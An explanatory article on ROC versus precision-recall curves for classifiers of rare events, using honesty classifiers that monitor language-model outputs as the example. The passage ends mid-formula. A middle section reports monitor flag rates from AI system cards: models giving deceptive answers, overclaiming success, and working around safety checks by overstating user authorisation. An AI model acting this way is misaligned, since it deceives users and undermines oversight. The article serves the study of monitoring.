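# ROC curves and precision-recall curves for classifiers of rare events, with honesty classifiers as the case

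## Two curves, one classifier and the effect of a low base rate

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. The two standard graphs of its performance are the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the precision-recall (PR) curve. The ROC curve came from signal detection theory and has long been used in medical diagnostics, while the PR curve came from the study of search and retrieval systems. Both are computed from the same counts of hits and errors, but they can give very different impressions of the same classifier when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about how to deal with this.

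An honesty classifier scores a language model's outputs for signs of dishonesty. Suppose one has an area under its ROC curve of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it scores 100,000 outputs from a model that is dishonest once in a thousand outputs. At a threshold where it flags 1% of the 99,900 honest outputs and half of the 100 dishonest ones, it raises 1,049 alarms, of which 999, or about 95%, are false.

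This result takes no bug and no bad luck. It follows from the definitions.

### Scores, thresholds and four counts

An honesty classifier gives each output a number, higher for outputs that look more dishonest. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every output that scores above it. Dishonest outputs are the positives, since they are what the classifier is there to find, and honest outputs are the negatives. Once the threshold is in place, every output falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. For the detector above:

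| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest | 50 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Honest | 999 (false positives, FP) | 98,901 (true negatives, TN) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,049 | 98,951 | 100,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts, as Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, set out:

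- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is TP / (TP + FN), the share of dishonest outputs that the classifier flags. Here it is 50 / 100 = 50%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest outputs that the classifier flags. Here it is 999 / 99,900 = 1%.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged outputs that really are dishonest. Here it is 50 / 1,049 = 4.8%.
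- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all outputs that are dishonest. Here it is 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so neither changes if the number of honest outputs doubles, as long as the new ones resemble the old. Precision is calculated from a column, which contains both classes, so it depends on how many outputs are in each class.

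Accuracy, the share of outputs that the classifier gets right, is of little use here. The example detector is right 98,951 times in 100,000, but a program that never flags anything is right 99,900 times. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that correct verdicts on the majority class dominate the score and hide poor detection of the minority class.

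### The ROC curve and what its area means

The counts in the table are for one threshold. The ROC curve covers every threshold, plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score, the classifier flags nothing, and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the classifier flags more outputs, until it flags everything and the curve ends at the top right corner, where both rates are 100%. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest-scoring outputs are mostly dishonest.

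The area under this curve (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, as Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) state in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. As the threshold falls, the curve moves a small step to the right each time the threshold passes an honest output. The height of the curve at that step is the share of dishonest outputs that score above that honest one. The area is the average of these heights over all the honest outputs, so it is the chance that a random dishonest output scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. Richardson and colleagues note that this links the AUC to the Mann-Whitney U statistic, an older test of whether one group tends to score higher than another.

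When dishonest outputs are rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still rank many honest outputs above each dishonest one. With 100 dishonest and 99,900 honest outputs, there are 9.99 million pairs of one dishonest and one honest output. An AUC of 0.95 means that the classifier ranks the dishonest output higher in 95% of these pairs. It gets the other 5%, or 499,500 pairs, wrong. That is an average of 4,995 honest outputs ranked above each dishonest one, or 5% of all the honest outputs.

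To draw the whole curve one has to assume something about the scores. Let the honest outputs' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the dishonest outputs' scores follow one with the same spread and a higher mean, d. The difference between a random dishonest score and a random honest score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, which gives

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

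where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.95, d has to be 2.326. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.326 as well, since 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. So the threshold falls on the mean of the dishonest scores, and half of them lie above it. That is where the recall of 50% comes from. The match between the two numbers is a coincidence of this particular AUC, but a convenient one. (Real scores are rarely so tidy, and a different detector could have the same AUC and a differently shaped curve.)

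### From the two rates to precision

Write π for the base rate and suppose there are n outputs. Then πn of them are dishonest, and the classifier flags a share TPR of those, which makes π·n·TPR true alarms. The other (1 − π)n are honest, and the classifier flags a share FPR of those, which makes (1 − π)·n·FPR false alarms. Precision is true alarms divided by all alarms, and n cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

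This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For the example, it gives 0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.0005 / 0.01049, or 4.8%, which matches the table.

The formula is easier to think with as a ratio of true alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The ratio TPR / FPR depends on the classifier and its threshold, and is 50 in the example. The ratio π / (1 − π) depends on the model being monitored, and is 1/999. Their product is about 1/20, so there are about twenty false alarms for every true one. On a test set that is half dishonest and half honest, π / (1 − π) is 1, so the same classifier at the same threshold gives fifty true alarms for every false one, a precision of 98%.

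Richardson and colleagues, who work on predicting rare events in biology, show the same effect in simulated data. At a single point on one classifier's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with one positive to nine negatives, and 0.39 with one positive to 99 negatives. The formula gives a TPR / FPR of roughly 60 in both cases, as expected for the same point on the curve.

By the same formula, a classifier needs a TPR / FPR ratio of 999 for half of its alarms to be true at a base rate of one in a thousand. At 50% recall, that means a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the 1% in the example.

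Can the example detector get there with a stricter threshold? Only by giving up most of its recall. Here it is at four thresholds, with counts out of 100 dishonest and 99,900 honest outputs, rounded to whole outputs:

| FPR | Recall | Dishonest outputs caught | False alarms | Precision, base rate 0.1% | Precision, base rate 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 85 | 9,990 | 0.8% | 89.5% |
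| 1% | 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% | 98.0% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 100 | 18% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 8 | 10 | 45% | 99.9% |

At the strictest of these settings nearly half of the alarms are true, but the detector misses 92 of the 100 dishonest outputs.

### The PR curve

The PR curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis, again over all thresholds. Pairing the recall column of the table above with either precision column gives four points on a PR curve. The curve from the last column stays near the top of the graph until recall is high, but on the curve for a base rate of 0.1%, precision is already below 5% when recall reaches one half.

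Researchers usually compute the area under the PR curve (PR area, or AUPRC) as average precision. They rank the outputs from highest score to lowest, record the precision at each dishonest output, and average those values. For the example detector, integrating the formula numerically gives a PR area of about 0.95 on the half-and-half test set and about 0.13 at a base rate of one in a thousand. Its ROC AUC is 0.95 in both cases.

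*Resolving power* (2023) recounts Davis and Goadrich's 2006 proof that the ROC and PR curves for a given dataset correspond one to one, because each point on either curve stands for one confusion matrix. Anyone who has the ROC curve can draw the PR curve if they also know the base rate, which the ROC curve does not contain. The areas under the curves cannot be converted this way, because each reduces a whole curve to one number. Even with the base rate, turning an AUC of 0.95 into a PR area requires the shape of the ROC curve.

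### What guessing scores

To interpret the area under either curve, we need to know what area an uninformative classifier would get. Suppose a classifier ignores the output and flags at random with probability q. It flags a share q of both the dishonest and the honest outputs, so TPR = FPR = q. As q runs from 0 to 1, this traces a diagonal ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5 whatever the base rate. In the precision formula q cancels, so precision equals the base rate π at every level of recall. The PR curve is therefore a horizontal line at π, and the area under it is also π.

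Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 at any base rate, but its PR area is about equal to the base rate. A PR area of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing on a test set that is half positives, but it is 500 times what guessing achieves when one case in a thousand is positive. The example detector's PR area of 0.13 is about 130 times the score from guessing, though it looks poor next to its AUC of 0.95.

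Hermary and colleagues checked these chance levels by simulation. They scored random predictions 100 times at each class ratio, with ratios ranging from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive. The average AUC stayed at about 0.5, while the average PR area roughly tracked the share of positives. In one of their examples, a common anomaly-detection benchmark built from CIFAR-10 images, 90% of the test images count as anomalies, so a PR area of 0.90 is no better than chance.

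They also found that the average AUC of a random classifier held steady but single runs varied widely. At the extreme ratios, runs that came out above 0.5 did so by about 0.25 on average, so a lucky random classifier could easily show an AUC of 0.75. A deviation of that size is expected when the smaller class has a single test item, because the AUC then depends entirely on where that item ranks. With 100 positives and many negatives, the standard deviation of a random classifier's AUC is only about 0.03. The floor of 0.5 is therefore reliable if the test set has enough positives, which is harder to arrange when events are rare.

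### Honesty classifiers and why their positives are rare

Honesty classifiers differ mainly in their input. Some use the model's written reasoning. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI defined deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and described a monitor that checks for deception in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Other classifiers, usually called probes, are small statistical models that use the language model's internal activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests such probes. Its main measure is the AUC, though it acknowledges that a lie detector in real use would need strict limits on false positives.

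Testing an honesty classifier also requires a definition of a lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The probe sees the question and the reply but not the instruction. This method produces clean labels and lets the researchers choose how common lies are in their data.

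Deception is less common in ordinary use, where most requests give a model little reason to mislead anyone and developers train against it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, for instance because a browsing tool was broken or a file was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a similar test, OpenAI's older model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time when asked about images that were not there. Yet in a sample of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged only about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of GPT-5's.

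Published rates of serious misbehaviour are far lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's internal traffic. A monitor gave each result a severity from 0 to 4, where 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. A similar exercise in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the severity-3 rate at 0.01%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These categories are broader than dishonesty, so severe dishonesty alone should be even rarer.

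Milder forms are much more common. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the same 54,218 tasks, and OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which draws on 8,600 real transcripts of AI coding agents, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. The base rate of dishonesty therefore varies by a factor of a thousand or so with the definition and the setting, and precision varies with it. If the example detector kept its 50% recall and 1% false-positive rate throughout, its precision would be 0.5% at a base rate of 0.01%, 3% at 0.063%, 48% at 1.8% and 89% at 13.62%.

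All of these are rates at which a monitor or automated judge raised a flag. A flag rate equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, where π is the base rate, so it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. The example detector flags 1.05% of outputs when only 0.1% are dishonest, so using its flag rate as the base rate would overstate dishonesty about tenfold. A very low flag rate does, however, limit how high the false-positive rate can be. Even if all 34 of the severe flags on GPT-6 Astra were mistakes, the monitor's false-positive rate at that severity was at most 0.063% on those tasks. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would have raised about 540 false alarms on them.

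### Four positions

Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which measure to report. Many, including Liu and colleagues, prefer the PR curve for rare events because a large number of false alarms can still be a tiny fraction of the negatives. Defenders of the ROC curve, such as Richardson and colleagues, reply that low precision reflects the dataset's mix as well as the classifier's skill. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the claim that the area under the PR curve is generally the better measure when positives are scarce. Others would keep the ROC curve but measure only its left-hand edge, where false-positive rates are low. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) justifies this on the grounds that even a rate of 10% may be too high for practical use. Still others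 argue that, because a classifier in use has one threshold, someone should choose that threshold and justify it by the harm its errors would cause. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out that neither curve nor the area under it directly shows where to set the threshold.

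## The case for precision-recall curves

Someone who reviews a classifier's alarms sees only the outputs it flagged and needs to know what share of those alarms are correct, which is the precision. The false-positive rate is calculated over the honest outputs, almost none of which reach a reviewer. The example detector has a low false-positive rate because it did not flag 98,901 honest outputs, but a reviewer still has to open all 1,049 alarms.

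*Beyond Churn* (2026) predicts which clients will move money out of a bank. The bank's teams have time to review only the clients with the highest scores, so the evaluation emphasises the area under the precision-recall curve and the precision within the top 1%.

A medical example shows how much the AUC can leave out. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 cancer patients to predict which complications doctors would record within two years. Its AUC was 0.75 for fungal infections and 0.74 for kidney disease, so it ranked patients about equally well for both. The PR areas were 0.101 and 0.372. Much of that gap comes from the base rates of about 3% and 15%. Critics of the PR curve see this as a flaw, since the model is about as good at one task as the other. Supporters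 reply that a doctor acting on the fungal-infection warnings would face more false alarms, and that a performance measure should reflect this.

### The same counts, drawn twice

Davis and Goadrich (2006) provided the mathematics for this position in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, although later papers often cite them for more than they proved. They prefer PR curves when positives are scarce, but their theorems are about how closely the two curves agree.

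The first theorem is the one-to-one match described earlier. It fails only at zero recall, where precision is zero regardless of the number of false positives and so does not determine that number.

One curve dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere. Davis and Goadrich's second theorem is that one classifier's curve dominates another's in ROC space exactly when it does so in PR space. At any fixed recall, both classifiers catch the same number of positives. The one with the better ROC curve does so at a lower false-positive rate, which on a fixed dataset means fewer false positives and therefore higher precision. The same reasoning in reverse shows that a better PR curve implies a better ROC curve.

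If one honesty classifier's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, the PR curves will lead to the same choice between them, but they can change how large the difference looks. Davis and Goadrich plotted two algorithms for detecting cancer. On the ROC graph, both looked close to perfect and close to each other. On the PR graph, one was clearly ahead, and both had a lot of room to improve.

The choice itself becomes contentious when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich constructed a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

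| | AUC | PR area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The classifier behind curve I ranks over half of the positives very high and the rest much lower. The areas for curve II result from mixing all 20 positives evenly among the 500 highest-scoring negatives, which gives a precision of 20 in 520 at every level of recall. A reviewer with time for only 20 outputs should prefer curve I, because curve II would probably turn up one positive or none, but a reviewer who has to find all 20 positives and can read 520 outputs should prefer curve II. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weather warnings. When the curves cross, no single forecast is best, and the choice depends on what the user needs. Choosing by PR area in effect favors the reviewer who is short of time. That is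 often right for rare events, but it is a choice about use and doesn't follow from the theorems.

### The misreading of specificity

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that people can be misled by ROC plots on imbalanced data because of "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". Specificity is the share of negatives that the classifier does not flag, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. A viewer who sees good recall at a modest false-positive rate may assume that most alarms are correct. But when negatives vastly outnumber positives, even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The ROC curve is still correct in such a case, but it does not show that the alarms are reliable.

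Their simulation, repeated 1,000 times, compared classifiers at five levels of skill. Each was tested on balanced data, with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and on imbalanced data, with 10,000 negatives instead. The two classifiers most useful for the argument both have an AUC of 0.8 but differ in early retrieval, which is how well they do among the highest-scoring items. For the one with poor early retrieval, the negatives' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the positives' scores bunch near 1, and many negatives therefore score as high as the positives. For the one with good early retrieval, the positives' scores are spread evenly and the negatives' scores bunch near 0, so the top of the ranking is nearly all positives.

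Saito and Rehmsmeier marked the point on the poor classifier's ROC curve where recall is 50%. On the balanced data it stands for 500 true positives and 160 false ones, and on the imbalanced data for 500 and 1,600. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. Their score distributions are simple enough to work out the other figures directly:

| | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
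| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 4% | 32% |
| Precision at 50% recall, balanced data | 76% | 89% |
| Precision at 50% recall, imbalanced data | 24% | 44% |
| PR area, imbalanced data | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The PR area separates two classifiers that have the same AUC, and it is higher for the one that most people looking for rare events would want. But the second row of the table comes from the ROC curve itself and shows the difference just as plainly. Saito and Rehmsmeier acknowledge that the good classifier is clearly better at the left of the ROC plot. However, no ROC curve can show the drop in precision from the balanced to the imbalanced data.

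They also checked how often researchers were exposed to the problem. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for genome-wide studies that used support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Of the 58 articles they could analyse, 33 used two-class classifiers on large imbalanced datasets, and in 24 of those the negatives outnumbered the positives at least tenfold. Of the 33, 22 used ROC analysis and four used PR analysis, including three that used both. The other ten used only single-threshold measures.

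Finally, they re-analysed one of these studies, which had introduced MiRFinder, a program that searches genomes for microRNA genes. They ran MiRFinder and four other tools on the study's test set (819 positives, 11,060 negatives) and on a new one they built from a worm's genome (111 positives, 13,444 negatives).

| Tool | AUC, original set | AUC, worm set | PR area, original set | PR area, worm set |
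| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

RNAfold's AUC of 0.964 on the original set looks excellent, but its PR area of 0.670 suggests that it raises many false alarms. On the worm set, RNAmicro has the highest AUC, but MiRFinder has the highest PR area and does better among the top-ranked candidates, where it can find a quarter of the genes with a quarter of its alarms correct.

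I would put less weight on another of their conclusions, that every tool except MiRFinder performs close to chance on the worm set.

The base rate there is 0.8%, so RNAmicro's PR area of 0.054 is between six and seven times what guessing would score. PR plots can make a classifier look worse than it is, because on a graph that runs from 0 to 1, lines at 5% and 1% both look close to zero. The worm set was also harder, not just more imbalanced, and the added difficulty showed in MiRFinder's AUC, which fell from 0.992 to 0.772. Saito and Rehmsmeier did not test readers, so how often people misread specificity remains an open question.

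### Joining the points and computing the area

A test set gives a limited number of points on a PR curve, and joining them with straight lines is a mistake, although it is fine on a ROC graph. Suppose a classifier has two thresholds, A and B, and its operator tosses a weighted coin for each output to decide which one to apply. The expected numbers of true and false positives then fall between those for A and B, in proportion to the weighting. Recall and the false-positive rate divide these counts by fixed totals, so they move along a straight line. Precision divides by the number of alarms, which changes with the weighting, so the path between two points on a PR graph is generally curved.

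Davis and Goadrich therefore interpolate the counts and calculate precision afterwards. Let s be the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive between A and B:

s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)

After x more true positives than at A,

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s·x)

and recall is (TP_A + x) divided by the number of positives. In their example there are 20 positives, threshold A gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and threshold B gives 10 and 30, so s is 5. The last column adds what a straight line would give:

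| True positives | False positives | Recall | Correct precision | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (A) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 (B) | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The error grows when the points are far apart and positives are rare. In another of their examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only measured point before the end of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Correct interpolation gives a PR area of 0.031, while a straight line gives 0.50.

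The best PR curve that a set of thresholds can produce also follows from the coin-tossing argument. The convex hull is the line over the top of the ROC points that never bends inwards, and any threshold below it does worse than some mixture of two others. Davis and Goadrich convert the hull into PR space and call the result the achievable PR curve. They warn against choosing the hull's thresholds on the test data, since that amounts to building a new classifier using the test labels. The thresholds should come from a separate tuning set.

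Average precision avoids the question of how to join the points. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a Python library for machine learning, uses the formula

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold, counting from the strictest. If no two scores are equal, recall rises only when the threshold passes a positive, and always by the same amount. The sum then equals the mean described earlier, which is also how Stanford NLP defines average precision for search results. Take four outputs with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1, of which the first and third are dishonest. Precision is 1/1 at the first dishonest output and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83.

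When scores are tied, *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) recommends adding all the tied items at once and reporting the base rate next to the result. A classifier that gives every output the same score then gets an average precision equal to the base rate, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) also note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Some programs instead start the curve at a precision of 1 and draw a straight line to the end. At a base rate of one in a thousand, that gives the same classifier an area of about 0.5 instead of the correct 0.001.

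This happens in widely used software. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested ten tools that they estimate researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier of immune cells, which labelled each cell only yes or no, the ten tools produced six different PR areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first under some calculations and last under others. Most of the tools agreed on the AUC. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method of calculation. An honesty classifier that rates outputs on a short scale, such as 0 to 4, often produces ties, so its PR area means little without those details.

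### The part of the graph no classifier can reach

Every point on a ROC graph is possible for some classifier, but this is not true of a PR graph. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, illustrate this with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A recall of 0.6 means 60 true positives, and a precision of 0.2 would then require 240 false positives, which is more than there are negatives. In general, with base rate π and recall r,

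precision ≥ πr / (1 − π + πr)

The worst possible classifier, which ranks every negative above every positive, follows this lower limit exactly. The area beneath it is

minimum PR area = 1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π) / π

and every classifier gets that much for free. It comes to 0.31 on a half-and-half test set, 0.05 at a base rate of 10%, and about 0.0005 at one in a thousand. Boyd and colleagues themselves say that the effect is negligible when positives are very rare, so the objection hardly touches a PR curve drawn at an honesty classifier's real base rate.

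The minimum matters more when researchers compare or average PR areas from test sets with different base rates, since it changes with the base rate. Boyd and colleagues propose a normalised area, which subtracts the minimum and rescales so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best 1. This removes only part of the dependence on the base rate. They trained a model on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and its PR area was 0.851 on a test set with the same mix and 0.330 on the original test set, where 4% were positive. The normalised areas were still 0.785 and 0.316.

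### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull proposed a more thorough repair in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015). They object that the PR curve's chance line moves with the base rate, that its points can't validly be joined by straight lines, and that its area averages precision in the wrong way. Researchers usually combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. The PR area takes an ordinary average of precision, so it can favour a classifier with worse F1 scores. Flach and Kull allow that the area can be read as the expected precision when every level of recall is equally likely, but they don't think an ordinary average is justified even then.

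Their starting point is that a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π. Any classifier whose precision or recall is below π has a lower F1 score than that, so they rescale both measures to run from 0 at π to 1 at perfection:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall)

On a graph of these two quantities, it is again valid to connect points with straight lines, and the classifier that flags everything sits in the same corner at any base rate. The area under the curve is also directly related to an expected F1 score, rescaled in the same way. Flach and Kull compared the measures on 886 classification tasks with 30 models each. The model with the highest PR area differed from the model with the highest new area in 24% of tasks, and from the model with the highest AUC in 29%. The choice of measure therefore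 affects which model ranks first, but the number of disagreements does not show which measure is right.

For rare events, the repair creates new problems. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a recall of 1% already has a recall gain of 0.90. Nine-tenths of the horizontal axis therefore covers recall between 0.1% and 1%, and the last tenth covers everything from 1% to 100%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found that the area is often undefined on small, imbalanced test sets. The curve has to start where recall equals the base rate, but if the highest-scoring item is a positive, recall may jump past that point. With P positives among n items and no ties, the first positive takes recall to 1/P, which is more than the base rate P/n whenever P² is less than n. In a test set of 100,000 outputs, this can happen when 316 or fewer are dishonest. Sutariya and Petersen offer a partial area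 that starts further along the curve, and note that the original software has not been maintained for years.

The rescaling also removes what the reviewer wanted to know. Putting the formula for precision into the definition of precision gain makes the base rate cancel, which leaves

precision gain = 1 − FPR / TPR

The example detector, with its 1% false-positive rate and 50% recall, has a precision gain of 0.98 at any base rate. The score stays the same even though one alarm in 51 is false on the half-and-half test set and 999 in 1,049 are false at a base rate of one in a thousand.

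## The case for the ROC curve

Flach and Kull removed the base rate from the PR curve, so their curve no longer shows what share of alarms are false. Defenders of the ROC curve are content to leave the base rate out. Richardson and colleagues argue that it belongs to the dataset, and that a measure of the classifier should not change when the dataset's mix of positives and negatives does. McDermott and colleagues make an independent argument that the areas under the two curves weight a classifier's mistakes differently, and that the rarity of positives does not settle which weighting to use.

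### Same classifier, different datasets

Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers. The negatives' scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positives' scores had the same spread and a mean of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the classifier. Each dataset had 10,000 items, with one positive for every one, nine or 99 negatives, and the researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three ratios, while its PR area fell steeply as positives became rarer. The expected values follow from the score distributions:

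| Classifier (mean positive score) | AUC, any ratio | PR area, 1:1 | PR area, 1:9 | PR area, 1:99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst (0.5) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Middle (1.0) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Best (1.5) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The classifiers rank in the same order in every column, so on any one of these datasets the best classifier by PR area would also be the best by AUC. Comparing PR areas across columns can reverse the ranking. The best classifier's PR area with nine negatives per positive is 0.48, which is lower than the worst classifier's 0.63 on balanced data. Anyone who compares the PR areas of two honesty classifiers from papers whose test sets contain different shares of lies therefore risks ranking the worse classifier higher.

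*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) repeats the demonstration while ruling out sampling noise. It draws 100 positives and 100 negatives from the score distributions of Richardson's best classifier, then builds a second set in which each negative appears 99 times. The two ROC curves are identical, but average precision is much lower on the second set.

In the simulation described earlier, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.39 at the same ROC point. Saito and Rehmsmeier thought the ROC curve conceals this kind of drop. Richardson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. A reader who knows the ROC point can calculate the precision for any base rate.

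Correcting the PR area for the base rate is difficult, although Hermary and colleagues consider deviations from chance easy to quantify. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling the area between a minimum and a maximum, but none of these corrections removed the dependence on the base rate. For the best classifier in the table, subtracting the chance level gives 0.35, 0.38 and 0.11 at the three ratios, and dividing by it gives 1.7, 4.8 and 11.5. Setting chance to 0 and perfection to 1 gives 0.71, 0.42 and 0.11. No single formula of this kind can work for every classifier, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the classifier's curve.

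### Which negatives are in the test set

Richardson and colleagues then turned to real data on antibodies. An antibody binds to its target with a region called the paratope, and a program called Paragraph predicts which of the antibody's building blocks belong to that region. In the test data, about 27% do. Paragraph's developers had reported that it clearly beat a simple baseline on PR area but not on AUC. (The baseline uses only how often each position belonged to the paratope in the training data.)

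| | AUC | PR area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Simple baseline | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Richardson and colleagues obtained the same AUC after resampling the negatives to balance the data, which suggests that the imbalance does not explain the narrow gap in AUC. Paragraph's advantage lies mostly among the highest-scoring items. When they measured only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates up to 10%, the gap widened to 0.07.

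They also changed the imbalance in two ways. Adding or removing negatives at random changed the PR area but not the AUC, as in the simulations. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised the AUC towards 1 and left the PR area unchanged.

This second result limits their own argument. Suppose the example detector, with its 100 dishonest and 99,900 honest outputs, also receives 900,000 honest outputs so plainly harmless that they all score below every dishonest one. There are still 499,500 wrongly ordered pairs, but the total grows from 9.99 million pairs to 99.99 million, so the AUC rises from 0.95 to 0.995. Any threshold at or above the lowest dishonest score produces the same alarms as before, so the PR area stays at 0.13.

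The AUC describes a classifier together with a population of negatives, and it depends on what those negatives are like but not on how many there are. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result holds when a change in the class ratio leaves the distribution of scores within each class the same. When it doesn't, they regard the change in AUC as correct, because the task has become easier. That is fair, but it does not help someone comparing published figures. An honesty classifier tested on short factual answers and one tested on long agent transcripts can differ in AUC only because their honest outputs differ.

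The ROC curve's invariance to the base rate has itself been criticized. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) points out that recall and the false-positive rate are both conditional on the true class, and argues that they are therefore not relevant to choosing a treatment. A doctor knows the test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts violence with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its high-risk flags are correct at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% at a base rate of 3%. The AUC is the same in both cases, so a court deciding whether to detain someone because of a flag can't use it to judge how likely the flag is to be correct.

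Richardson and colleagues would not dispute those numbers. Precision combines a classifier's error rates with the base rate, and the ROC curve leaves the base rate out. That is an advantage when comparing classifiers or predicting performance at a new base rate. Judging one classifier in one setting also requires the base rate there.

### How much each mistake counts

McDermott and colleagues attack the PR area on its home ground, a single dataset with a fixed base rate. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positives. For a positive with score t, let FPR(t) be the share of negatives that score above t, and let F(t) be the share of all items that do, which they call the firing rate. With π as the base rate,

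AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

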